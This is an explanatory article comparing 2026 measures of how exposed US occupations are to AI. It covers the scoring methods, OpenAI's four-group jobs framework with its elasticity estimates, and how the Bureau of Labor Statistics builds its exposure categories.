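# OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework compared with other 2026 measures of occupational AI exposure

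## What it means for an occupation to be exposed to AI

An occupation's exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) measures how far AI could do, speed up or assist with its work. An occupation here is a category of job in the US government's Standard Occupational Classification, such as "data entry keyers". Researchers were scoring occupations this way before ChatGPT existed, and in 2026 five organisations published US estimates that build on such scores or are closely related to them. They are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts and projects jobs; Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models; the consultancy McKinsey; and Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University. The five differ in how they answer the question most readers have, which is which jobs AI puts at risk.

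OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists software developers among the jobs likely to reorganize, because AI can already write code but employers still need people to use judgement and take responsibility for the result. The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026) ranks them first among the well-paid occupations that BLS rates as very highly exposed and still expects to grow, with 174,700 openings up to 2035. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* gives them an exposure score of 89.5 out of 100 and names them first among the occupations that stand to lose the most total income. Anthropic looks at the tasks people already do with Claude, and reports 75 percent coverage for computer programmers, a separate occupation in the classification, but only 33 percent for computer and mathematical work as a whole. McKinsey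 counts the hours of work that technology could automate.

Some of the differences between these measures reflect disagreement about the future, but many come from measuring different things. This is easiest to see by following how an exposure score is made.

### From tasks to a score

Nearly every score starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, activities and abilities that make up each occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Each task belongs to one occupation. Acute care nurses, for example, set up and monitor invasive equipment such as ventilators and catheters. O*NET also links tasks to broader work activities that many occupations share. Casino cage workers and online merchants share the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions", so a score based on that activity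 alone would treat them alike, even though cage workers cash cheques for patrons in person and merchants email confirmations.

Most later work borrows the scoring rule of Eloundou and colleagues, three of whose four authors had OpenAI affiliations. Each task gets one of three scores:

- 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality;
- 0.5 if the model alone could not do that, but extra software built on top of it could;
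- 0 otherwise.

"No loss of quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The raters had to assume a worker of average skill with a laptop, and a model that could process about 2,000 words of text and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. Summarising a medium-length document therefore scored 1. Summarising a longer document, searching an organisation's own files, and work that needed a system able to read or create images scored 0.5. Repairing faulty products on a production line scored 0 because it is manual work.

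A task scored 0.5, like a task scored 1, takes half as long or less, but only once extra software exists. Eloundou and colleagues give it the lower score because somebody first has to invest in that software. A task can also score high and still need a person. Prescribing medication, a task of allergists, scores 0.5 even though a doctor must still make the final decision. The average occupation's score depends heavily on the weight given to software. In the human ratings, it is 0.30 under the rule above, 0.14 if only the 1s count, and 0.46 if tasks that need extra software count in full.

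The last step is to average the task scores into one number for the occupation. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O*NET labels "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones and did not account for the time spent on each. They concede that ignoring how much each task matters to the job produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. The 2026 measures from the two AI companies instead weight tasks by the time workers spend on them. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), the full report behind OpenAI's article, gives the example of an occupation whose workers spend 70 percent of their task time on exposed tasks, which makes its theoretical exposure 70 percent. Theoretical exposure is judged from what AI should be able to do.

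An invented occupation shows the arithmetic. Suppose that "claims visitors" work 40 hours a week for an insurer and have four tasks.

| Task | Hours a week | Score | Hours × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect damaged homes in person | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Write inspection reports from notes | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Search the insurer's records for similar claims | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Translate claimants' letters | 4 | 1 | 4 |
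| Total | 40 | | 17 |

Dividing 17 by 40 gives a score of 0.425. A plain average of the four task scores would give 0.625, because it counts the translating, which takes half a day, as heavily as the inspections, which take half the week. Richmond counts a task in full whether or not it needs extra software. By that measure, claims visitors spend 20 of their 40 hours, or 50 percent, on exposed tasks. The same four judgements can therefore yield 42.5, 50 or 62.5 percent, depending on how they are combined, and headlines seldom mention which method was used.

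None of those figures measures how much of the job AI would take over. If every exposed task barely met the threshold, AI would save claims visitors seven hours a week on reports and letters, and three more once someone had built the search software, for a total of ten hours, or a quarter of the week.

Task scores are judgements that vary between raters. Eloundou and colleagues used human raters, who mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to, and also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, apply a similar rule. The human raters and GPT-4 gave a task the same score about two-thirds of the time. When software-dependent tasks were counted in full, 15 occupations were completely exposed according to the human scores and 86 according to GPT-4's. Agreement was much closer for whole occupations than for single tasks, so a ranking of occupations deserves more trust than the score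 of any one task.

A more basic concern is that a job may not be a bundle of separate tasks. Eloundou and colleagues accept that their analysis largely fails if it is not. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, all five studies behind the agency's own ranking make the same assumption and ignore bottlenecks, the slow steps that hold up the rest of a job. For example, writing reports faster doesn't reduce the time a claims visitor spends travelling to each house.

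### The older studies that the 2026 measures reuse

Four other studies supply scores or usage data to one or more of the 2026 measures. Felten, Raj and Seamans worked from abilities instead of tasks, asking survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated about 2,000 work activities for their "suitability for machine learning" (techniques in which software learns from data). Digital Planet uses their scores alongside Felten's. Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang used the approach of Eloundou and colleagues and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, score the tasks.

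*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measures observed exposure, which is exposure judged from the tasks that appear in records of real AI use. The Microsoft researchers analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, and used a language model to match each one to O*NET's work activities. An occupation scores high if its activities appear often enough in the conversations, if Copilot tends to complete them, and if it can handle a fair part of the work involved. The results correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, which is reassuring given how different the methods are, although Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores were too low for proofreaders and software developers.

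The evidence behind these measures is dated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics dates the AI capabilities assumed by Felten, Eloundou, Eisfeldt and their co-authors to mid-2023 at the latest, and the machine-learning ratings that Digital Planet uses go back to 2018. Only Microsoft's evidence is more recent, and most of it comes from 2024. Richmond gives the example of two software developer tasks, training users and meeting with management, which the older ratings treat as less exposed but AI can now do in some formats. The old scores therefore probably understate what AI can do today. They may also rank occupations in the wrong order, depending on how evenly AI has improved across different kinds of work. If it has improved most on tasks that once scored 0, the order will have changed too.

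### Exposure, automation, augmentation and displacement

An exposure score does not show whether AI will do a task for a person (automation) or help the person do it (augmentation). Eloundou and colleagues describe exposure as a proxy for economic impact and deliberately do not separate the two. Writing a report scores 1 whether a claims visitor asks a chatbot to tidy up her draft or the insurer's software turns her notes into a finished report without her.

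Records of use can roughly distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that performs their tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues labelled each conversation with the work activities the user was trying to do and those the AI performed. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets did not overlap. For example, a cook who asks for help with a recipe is preparing food, while the chatbot is explaining something. They infer that AI is more likely to assist in occupations with a lot of physical work, such as food preparation and repair, and to perform tasks directly in media and finance. Anthropic's score gives automated use full weight and augmentative use half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not make this distinction in its categories.

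Displacement is the loss of existing jobs because AI does the work, and a high exposure score doesn't necessarily lead to it. The law can prevent it. Court reporters rank near the top of some exposure measures, but Richmond points out that most US jurisdictions still require a person to certify the transcript. Demand can also limit job losses, because people may buy more of a service if AI makes it cheaper. Economists measure this response as demand elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of -1.5, a 10 percent price cut raises sales by 15 percent, which could keep as many people in work as before or more. Richmond places software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, though the estimates come from a language model, not market data.

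Augmentation can also reduce employment. A law firm that needs a lawyer's name on every case may still employ fewer lawyers if each can handle many more cases and clients do not bring many more. One of Digital Planet's main claims is that when AI makes workers more efficient, firms can produce more with the same number of people and so have less need to hire, often at entry level first. The group defines vulnerability as the share of an occupation's jobs that it projects will be lost to AI. This projection does not count any new jobs that AI creates.

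Occupations that are highly exposed to AI can have very different job prospects. TechInformed points to customer service representatives and web developers, both of which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) places in its highest exposure category. BLS projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5 percent for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers. In *Employment Projections* (2026), released on the same day as the exposure categories, BLS assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, so the projected growth is only weak evidence that AI will not displace web developers.

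The five 2026 measures cover different steps between exposure and displacement. BLS measures only exposure, and Anthropic adds evidence of AI use. McKinsey's best-known figure is a technical automation potential of 57 percent, which is the share of work hours that demonstrated technology could automate, whether or not anyone adopts it. OpenAI also considers whether the work needs a human and how demand responds, but it does not forecast job losses. Only Digital Planet quantifies job losses.

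| Publisher | Date | Unit measured | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2026 | Occupations, sorted into four groups by likely kind of change | Near term; demand estimates look two to three years ahead |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | August 2026 | An occupation's exposure relative to other occupations | None; the categories are not a forecast |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | Share of an occupation's tasks, weighted by time, already done with Claude | None; based on recorded use |
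| McKinsey | September 2026; work-hours figure from November 2025 | Share of work hours that technology could automate; job transitions | Technology already demonstrated, for the work-hours figure |
| Digital Planet, Tufts University | Early 2026 | Share of an occupation's jobs lost to AI | Two to five years |

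## OpenAI's four groups of occupations

OpenAI released its AI Jobs Transition Framework in April 2026 to show what might happen to jobs that score high on AI exposure. Axios published the first account of it, *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*, on 16 April, and OpenAI published a web article on 25 April. Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist at the company, wrote the full report.

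Richmond argues that exposure alone is not enough to predict which jobs AI will automate, redesign or expand. A teacher could hand lesson plans and much of the marking to AI but would still have to be in the classroom. Some administrative jobs with only moderate exposure could still shrink if the exposed tasks are the central ones, if those tasks don't require a person, and if lower prices don't bring in much more work. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that even full automation of a task can lead to either layoffs or more hiring and higher wages in an occupation. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* called Richmond's paper insightful for trying to move the discussion beyond exposure rankings.

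### Three questions

Richmond sorts 921 occupations with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Can people use AI extensively in this occupation?
2. Is that use likely to reduce the number of workers needed?
3. Could the work go on with much less human involvement?

The first "no" decides the group. An occupation with three yeses is at high automation risk.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Answers | Examples in OpenAI's web article |
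|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | Yes, yes, yes | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders, some bookkeeping and administrative roles |
| Reorganize | 24% | Yes, yes, no | Lawyers, accountants, software developers, financial analysts, teachers |
| Grow with AI | 12% | Yes, no | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, personal financial advisers, some health-care professionals |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No | Electricians, plumbers, roofers, construction labourers, many food-service workers |

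Data-entry clerks mostly process standardised information, and OpenAI doubts that demand for this will grow enough to make up for the labour saved. Lawyers can already get AI to draft contracts, but their clients still want a person to judge unusual cases and take responsibility. Tutoring and financial advice are too expensive for many households, so lower prices could bring in new customers. Electricians may use AI for scheduling and estimates, but it can't install the wiring. OpenAI expects delays even in the high-risk group, because employers have to redesign workflows, manage the AI's errors and work out whether it is cheaper than their current staff.

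Press coverage concentrated on the 18 percent. Kollmeyer, in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, wrote that "just" 18 percent of jobs were at relatively higher risk. But by OpenAI's own sorting, AI is likely to reduce the number of workers needed in the reorganize group too, and the two groups together hold 42 percent of US jobs. The reorganize group differs only in that the work would still need people, though perhaps fewer of them. In April Richmond wrote that these jobs "may see declining employment". By July OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* defined them as jobs whose day-to-day tasks could change substantially, without mentioning possible job losses.

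The groups' average exposure supports the argument that exposure alone is too crude a guide to what will happen to jobs. Weighted by employment, theoretical exposure averages 90 percent in the high-risk group, 72 percent in the group that may grow, 67 percent in the reorganize group and 27 percent in the group with less immediate change. A ranking by exposure alone would therefore tend to put jobs that may grow in number between those at high risk and those that may be reorganized.

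The examples in the table are less certain than the percentages beside them. Axios and Kollmeyer, both writing a week before the web article, put software development in the group that grows and teaching in the group with less immediate change. OpenAI puts both in the reorganize group, though it calls them only "plausible examples". For software developers, the earlier placement fits Richmond's method better, because a highly exposed occupation with very elastic demand should be in the group that grows.

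OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of all 921 occupations by group, which would settle such cases. Its data release of 26 October 2026, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), covers 165 broad work activities in nearly 100 countries. The company's data page, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), did not mention an occupation list at the start of December. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in November, is a separate study of freelance work and does not revise the groups. Most workers therefore cannot look up their job's group.

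### When a job still needs a person

The answer to the third question depends on what OpenAI calls human necessity, meaning a legal, relational or physical reason why a person must stay in the job. Regulatory necessity applies where a licensed person has to approve the work or someone has to answer for the result, as with judges and lawyers. Relational necessity applies where a service's value lies in trust, care, persuasion or teaching. Physical necessity applies where someone has to act in the physical world, as plumbers and physical therapists do. Richmond had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 assign the occupations to these categories by applying a set of rules to their titles and descriptions. If several reasons apply, physical necessity takes priority, followed by regulatory and then relational.

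Richmond uses a strict version of the measure, which ignores a customer's mere preference for dealing with a person. AI may already be able to do nearly all the tasks of a customer service representative who works online or by phone. Many callers would still rather talk to a human, but the strict version doesn't count that preference, so the occupation has no protection on the third question.

Richmond concedes that relational necessity rests largely on what people prefer today and could change over time, so the boundary is less firm than the word "necessity" suggests. The framework counts a parent's wish for a human teacher but not a caller's wish for a human agent. That distinction may be justified, since a teacher also supervises children, but GPT-5.4 had to classify hundreds of occupations for which the answer is less obvious.

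Even the published examples are inconsistent. Richmond lists nurses under relational necessity in one place but stresses physical care and accountability in another. Under the priority rule, nurses belong in the physical category, and *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, a June follow-up (Richmond, 2026), puts them there. The inconsistency probably doesn't change which group nurses fall into, because the third question is only about whether the work needs a person, not why. But it suggests that nobody has checked the categories very closely.

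Nor is human necessity permanent. Better robots could weaken the physical kind, and new laws the regulatory kind.

### What happens when the work gets cheaper

The second question, about numbers of workers, depends on demand elasticity. To estimate it, Richmond gave a language model each occupation's description, tasks and work activities from O*NET. The model first identified what the occupation produces, such as legal advice, software features or restaurant service. It then estimated how much more people, firms and governments would buy over the next two to three years if the price to customers fell by 10 percent and quality stayed the same.

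OpenAI prompted the model to keep its elasticity estimate close to zero where something other than price determines the quantity demanded, such as emergencies, legal mandates, public budgets or insurance rules. For example, cheaper firefighting does not lead to more fires. The estimate was to be larger where a lower price would bring in new buyers, more frequent use or more customised work. Firefighters are accordingly among the least elastic occupations and graphic designers and software developers among the most, with physical therapists, editors and dental hygienists in between.

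Richmond's account of this step is inconsistent on two points. The model is GPT-5.4 in the main text but GPT-5.4-mini in the appendix. The main text also describes the estimate at one point as the response of demand for workers, but according to the appendix, the model was told to consider only demand for the goods or services. The appendix's description of the estimate makes more sense, because the framework needs the effect on sales to work out the effect on jobs.

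Richmond reports that the estimates are largely consistent with those in the economics literature, but the comparison is limited. It cites a 2013 paper by the economists Autor and Dorn, who noted that demand for manual work is often relatively insensitive to price. The model's figures of -0.7 for childcare workers and -0.8 for both home health aides and maids do fit that description, since they are closer to zero than -1. But they are not especially low, because the median for European occupations in Richmond's June report is about the same, at 0.7 in absolute value. Richmond also names home health aides among the least elastic US occupations, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of -0.8 when teachers are much closer to zero.

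For teachers, the model's estimates range from -0.3 to -0.45. Richmond compares these with a figure of -0.72 for Wisconsin, citing a 2025 paper by Angerhofer and co-authors. The paper matching this citation, *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining* (Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg, 2025), studies pay bargaining between teacher unions and school districts in Pennsylvania from 2013 to 2020. It models labour demand, meaning how many teachers districts employ at a given wage. Labour demand differs from how much more schooling people would want if schooling were cheaper, and the model was told to leave labour demand out. Even taken at face value, the published figure is 1.6 to 2.4 times the size of the model's estimates. It would not move teachers into the group that grows, because all of these figures are below 1 in size, but it is weak support for the method.

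### A worked example

Richmond publishes no formula for the effect on employment. The rule of thumb below is an illustration and not OpenAI's own calculation:

employment change ≈ exposed share × productivity gain × (size of elasticity − 1)

In a hypothetical occupation, 90 percent of the work is exposed, the average for the high-risk group, and AI makes workers 10 percent more productive at the exposed tasks. Each unit of output then needs about 9 percent less labour. If wages are the only cost and employers pass the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls by about 9 percent. With an elasticity of 0.8 in size, customers buy 7.2 percent more, which offsets most of the labour saved, and employment falls by about 1.8 percent. With an elasticity of 1.4, customers buy 12.6 percent more and employment rises by about 3.6 percent.

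At an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel out. Exposure and the productivity gain determine how big the change is, but only the elasticity determines whether jobs are gained or lost. A modest error in the elasticity, such as 1.1 instead of 0.9, can therefore move an occupation from one of the two groups that may lose jobs to the group that may grow.

The assumption about prices matters just as much. Employers may keep part of the saving as profit, and wages are never the only cost, so the price may fall by much less than 9 percent. The table also shows the result if only half the saving reaches customers.

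| Size of elasticity | Employment change if the whole saving reaches customers | Employment change if half does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.8% | −5.4% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −4.5% |
| 1.4 | +3.6% | −2.7% |

In the right-hand column, employment grows only if the elasticity is above 2. The scale on Richmond's chart of US elasticities stops at 1.8, so lower prices alone would not increase employment in any occupation. This is too pessimistic as a prediction because AI can also raise demand by making a service faster, better or easier to get, and Richmond's June report includes those effects. However, according to the same report, OpenAI does not observe how much of a productivity gain reaches customers as lower prices. The estimate that 12 percent of jobs may grow with AI therefore depends on an assumption about pricing as well as on the elasticities.

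### How reliable the inputs are

A language model supplies two of the framework's three inputs, the elasticities and the judgements of human necessity. The third, exposure, comes from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

Richmond's elasticity estimates follow the approach of *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), a paper written partly at OpenAI. It compared GPT's labels with human ones on more than 1,000 tasks and found the two generally indistinguishable. In a typical task, GPT read a text and rated some quality of it, such as how populist a speech was. Asirvatham and colleagues also tested whether the ratings came from the text and not from facts the model had memorised. The elasticity estimates cannot pass that test, because a description of what lawyers do contains no information about how many more wills people would have drawn up if lawyers charged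 10 percent less. The model has to rely on what it learned in training, so its skill at rating speeches is little evidence that its elasticity estimates are accurate.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, describe the usual remedy, which is to collect a small sample of properly measured cases, compare the model's answers with it and correct for the errors. Without such a sample, researchers cannot tell how large the errors are. In tests on financial and political data, Ludwig and colleagues found that changing the model or the wording of the prompt could change the size of a result and even its sign. Such instability is a problem for elasticities because much depends on whether they are above or below 1. Richmond cites a few published figures, but they cannot replace a validation sample.

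Exposure ratings can be unstable too. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, had language models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. When the models had no outside evidence, changing only the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, changed the rating for more than 20 percent of the pairs. Giving the models news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do reduced that share to below 1.6 percent. It also slightly raised the correlation between the ratings and records of what people do with Claude, by 3.5 to 9.2 percent depending on the model.

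Mouchel and colleagues count the 2023 exposure ratings among those a model made without evidence. This is only partly fair, since Eloundou and colleagues also used human raters. The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI's other two inputs, which came from job descriptions and a model's general knowledge. Richmond has not reported how many occupations would change group on a second run of the same prompts.

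The report is also unclear about which kind of exposure it uses to sort occupations. In most of the report, Richmond sorts them by theoretical exposure and then uses ChatGPT records to confirm the result, noting that use is about three times as heavy in the high-risk group as in jobs under less immediate pressure. But the appendix lists observed exposure, which comes from those same ChatGPT records, among the measures used to sort occupations into groups. If observed exposure helped determine the groups, the heavier use in the high-risk group does not independently confirm them.

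The cutoff for "extensive" use is equally unclear. One of the report's charts has a dividing line at about 15 hours of strongly exposed tasks in a 40-hour week. The line is labeled "half-week cutoff", although 15 hours is 37.5 percent of the week.

The largest group, occupations with less immediate change, contains 46 percent of US jobs and has two definitions. In the flowchart, occupations are in this group because AI cannot do much of their work. Roofers fit that definition. In the text, Richmond defines it as occupations whose exposure, human necessity and elasticity do not yet point clearly to one outcome. This could also include jobs that AI may change a great deal in ways nobody can yet predict, and "less change" would falsely reassure those workers. It would be useful to know how many jobs are in the group because of low exposure and how many because the outcome is unclear.

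The totals vary as well. The report's introduction gives 153.7 million jobs, or 99.7 percent of US employment, and its flowchart gives 147.9 million. OpenAI's web article gives about 148 million in the text and 152 million in its own flowchart. Depending on the total, 18 percent comes to between 26.6 and 27.7 million jobs. Most mentions of the reorganize group put it at 24 percent of jobs, but one puts it at 25 percent. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall picture, but they make the results harder to reproduce.

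### OpenAI's reply

Richmond anticipates much of this, stating several times that the groups are not forecasts of job losses and show only where pressure may appear first. The report calls elasticity the "least directly observed" part of the framework and describes the estimates as structured approximations that cannot replace good causal evidence. It also lists effects that the framework captures poorly or not at all, including wage changes, spillovers between occupations and the extra money that lower prices leave people to spend elsewhere.

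Some of the caveats suggest that the framework may overstate how readily AI replaces people, because it treats a job as a collection of separate tasks. Automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable, since workers can concentrate on the tasks that are hardest for AI. Another caveat is that AI could eventually make some work so cheap and plentiful that demand cannot keep up, and then even occupations with elastic demand would lose jobs. Richmond considers this potentially critical in the long run but does not say when it might happen.

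Richmond proposes correspondingly modest uses for the framework. For high-risk jobs, Richmond recommends early-warning systems, retraining and help with moving to other work. The recommendations for jobs that will reorganize are staffing standards and professional guidance, and those for jobs that may grow are policies that widen access to the services they provide. A government could follow this advice even if the estimate that 18 percent of jobs are at risk is not exact.

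The framework would still need to put the right occupations in each group, and the reply does not fully address this. Spending retraining money on an occupation that is about to grow would be a waste, whatever the groups are called. Richmond promised a technical appendix with more details of the method and tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by the start of December 2026.

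### The same method in Europe

The June report explains some of the method, including the cutoffs Richmond uses to sort occupations from ESCO, the EU's classification of occupations. Occupations with theoretical exposure below 50 percent go in the group with less immediate change. Of the rest, an occupation joins the group that may grow if the model predicts that a 10 percent productivity gain on its exposed tasks would raise employment. The remaining occupations go in the reorganize group if they need a person or if their expected decline in employment is 0.5 percent or less, and in the high-risk group otherwise.

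Two European examples show how much the classification depends on demand elasticity. Employment agents and travel agents both have no identified need for a person. Richmond treats demand for employment agents as inelastic and expects automation pressure, but treats demand for travel agents as elastic, so lower prices should bring them more business. That prediction may need supporting evidence, given how online booking hurt travel agencies.

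| | Less immediate change | Reorganize | Grow with AI | High automation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46% | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| European Union | 47% | 27% | 12% | 14% |
| Germany | 44% | 27% | 12% | 17% |
| Luxembourg | 25% | 41% | 22% | 13% |
| Romania | 59% | 20% | 11% | 10% |

The differences between EU countries come entirely from their mix of jobs. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts workers in broad occupational categories, and Richmond divides each category among the four groups in the same proportions for every country. Suppose 60 percent of clerical jobs are at high risk. Clerks would then add six percentage points to the high-risk share of employment in a country where they make up a tenth of the workforce, and three points where they make up a twentieth. The calculation does not account for differences in law, wages or use of AI. Luxembourg's large share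 of jobs that may grow is therefore a result of its job mix and does not measure how well the country has prepared.

Those proportions depend partly on US data, since Richmond used US employment figures to estimate how many people work in each detailed occupation within a broad category. In a check against actual Finnish job counts, none of the four shares moved by more than 0.85 percentage points, which is reassuring about the use of US figures. The check does not test whether the occupations are in the right groups. The US and European classifications also don't match closely. Of the 4,210 links between their occupations, only 498 are exact and 2,053 are broad. Another 136 European occupations have no exposure score and so no group.

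The comparison between the EU and the United States is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026) highlights the EU's smaller high-risk share. Richmond attributes it to the mix of occupations, since relatively more Europeans work in manufacturing, skilled trades, care and public services, and relatively more Americans in management, sales and digital business services. That is plausible, but Richmond also produced new estimates of human necessity and elasticity for Europe, so the labels differ as well as the mix.

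The rule for borderline cases may have changed too. In the US report, occupations that do not need a person count as high-risk if the effect of demand is "insufficient or ambiguous". In the EU report, such occupations go to the reorganize group if the expected decline is small. If OpenAI did treat them differently, Europe's share of high-risk jobs is four points lower partly because of the sorting rule, not because of the work Europeans do.

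## The exposure categories of the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 27 August 2026, BLS released a table that sorts 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. Workers who cannot look up their occupation in OpenAI's framework can look it up in this table. The following week, Wallace's *What to expect from Friday's jobs report* included an interactive version for CNN's readers. The categories roughly correspond to Richmond's first question, whether people can use AI extensively in an occupation, and do not address the other two.

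### Why BLS published exposure separately

The Bureau of Labor Statistics released the categories with its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. It called them a "new data product" that compares occupations.

BLS's employment projections reflect AI only in part, because they mostly extend past trends. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS staff adjust those trends for new technology cautiously and only when the evidence is convincing. Most of the changes they expect from AI are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and legal services. An occupation outside those fields could therefore include many tasks that AI can do, yet have a projection that hardly reflects AI. Publishing exposure separately lets readers see that the occupation is exposed without requiring BLS to estimate the effect on its employment.

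BLS was already using exposure scores in its own research to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. In a presentation on the National Academies' website, it described using Felten's scores and later those of Eloundou and colleagues. Outside analysts had less data. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026), published in May, covered only 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed, which together accounted for about 10 million jobs.

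BLS used exposure scores to help decide which occupations to examine for AI effects, so the projections and the new categories are not independent. If very highly exposed occupations have weaker projections, part of the reason may be that staff looked for AI effects there first.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics offers the categories as information for career planning, reasoning that AI's effects on employment are highly uncertain but still matter to someone choosing an occupation. It warns against reading a category as a forecast of employment, wages or productivity, or as an estimate of how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it. The caution is sound, since none of the five exposure measures behind the categories uses data on hiring, pay or prices.

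A student can learn only a limited amount from the table. A "very high" rating suggests that AI could play a large part in the work, which might be a reason to learn to use AI well or to choose another career. BLS's projections give some indication of which, but the agency does not regard them as forecasts either. They describe what would happen if the agency's assumptions held.

### From five sources to four categories

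Three of the five sources, Felten et al., Eloundou et al. and Eisfeldt et al., measure theoretical exposure. The other two measure observed exposure, Anthropic's from the use of Claude and Microsoft's from the use of Copilot. The raw scores are not comparable, because a 0.4 based on a survey about abilities means something different from a 0.4 based on chatbot use.

BLS therefore replaces each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score in the same source. An occupation that outscores 80 percent of the others has a rank of 0.80, whatever its raw score.

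Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their scores, combining two sets of ratings, human and GPT-4, with three ways of counting tasks that need extra software. BLS therefore ranks the occupations on each version and takes the median of the six ranks. How these tasks are counted makes a large difference to average exposure, but it probably matters less for the ranks, because counting them more generously raises the scores of many occupations together.

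Some sources do not cover every occupation, so 211 of the 4,155 possible ranks (831 occupations in each of five sources), or 5 percent, were missing. BLS imputed, or predicted, the missing ranks from the occupation's ranks in the other sources and its major group, one of 22 broad families of occupations such as office and administrative support.

Only five percent of the ranks are missing, but all of the gaps fall in 75 occupations, which lack an average of 2.8 of their five ranks. Their categories depend heavily on about two real measurements and on what is typical of similar jobs, so BLS could easily misplace an unusual occupation in an otherwise uniform family.

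BLS then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks. If an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 and observed ranks of 0.70 and 0.90, both medians are 0.80. The table shows what happens if one rank drops to 0.10.

| Invented case | Theoretical ranks | Median | Observed ranks | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.80 |
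| One theoretical rank drops | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.80 |
| One observed rank drops | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.50 |

An outlier among the three theoretical ranks would have lowered their average from 0.77 to 0.60, but it doesn't change their median. There are only two observed ranks, so their median equals their average, and one outlier lowers it from 0.80 to 0.50.

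The measure of observed use is therefore less reliable, and its two sources can differ for several reasons. Anthropic counts only work-related use and includes requests that other companies' software sends to Claude, whereas Microsoft's researchers scored chatbot conversations by broad work activity. If an occupation ranks 0.10 on one measure and 0.90 on the other, its combined rank of 0.50 is far from both.

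The theoretical dimension is steadier, but two of its three sources have a lot in common because Eisfeldt and her co-authors applied the scoring rule of Eloundou and colleagues. The combined theoretical rank is the median of the three, so it cannot fall outside the range between the ranks from those two studies. If they are 0.90 and 0.80, Felten's score cannot bring the result below 0.80, however low it is. In practice, the theoretical dimension mostly reflects the scoring rule that the two studies share.

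Each occupation now has two numbers, one for theoretical exposure and one for observed exposure. BLS divides the occupations into four categories with a clustering algorithm, which groups occupations with similar numbers. In its account of the method, BLS does not name the algorithm or give the boundaries between categories. An occupation with 0.80 for both types of exposure should be in or near the top category. The category of an occupation with 0.80 for theoretical exposure and 0.30 for observed exposure is harder to guess, and a worker could not tell from the category alone that AI may be capable of much more of the job than people currently use it for.

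### Which occupations are in the categories

TechInformed reports that BLS rates 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, as very highly exposed. The other 625 occupations fall into the three lower categories. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) also lists personal financial advisers as very highly exposed, and names firefighters, dental hygienists, and maids and housekeeping cleaners among those with low exposure.

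OpenAI separates occupations that BLS groups together. It names personal financial advising as a job that may grow with AI but finds no strict need for a person in customer service work done online or by phone.

The 206 occupations make up almost exactly a quarter of the list. Percentile ranks spread occupations between 0 and 1 no matter how exposed they are, and an algorithm that divides fairly evenly spread points into four groups tends to produce groups of similar size. The share therefore doesn't mean that AI threatens a quarter of occupations. If AI were half as capable but every source still ranked the occupations in the same order, BLS would have found the same 206.

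The count also weights every occupation equally, whether it employs thousands of people or millions. BLS projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5 percent, or 141,800 jobs, which implies that the occupation has about 2.8 million workers.

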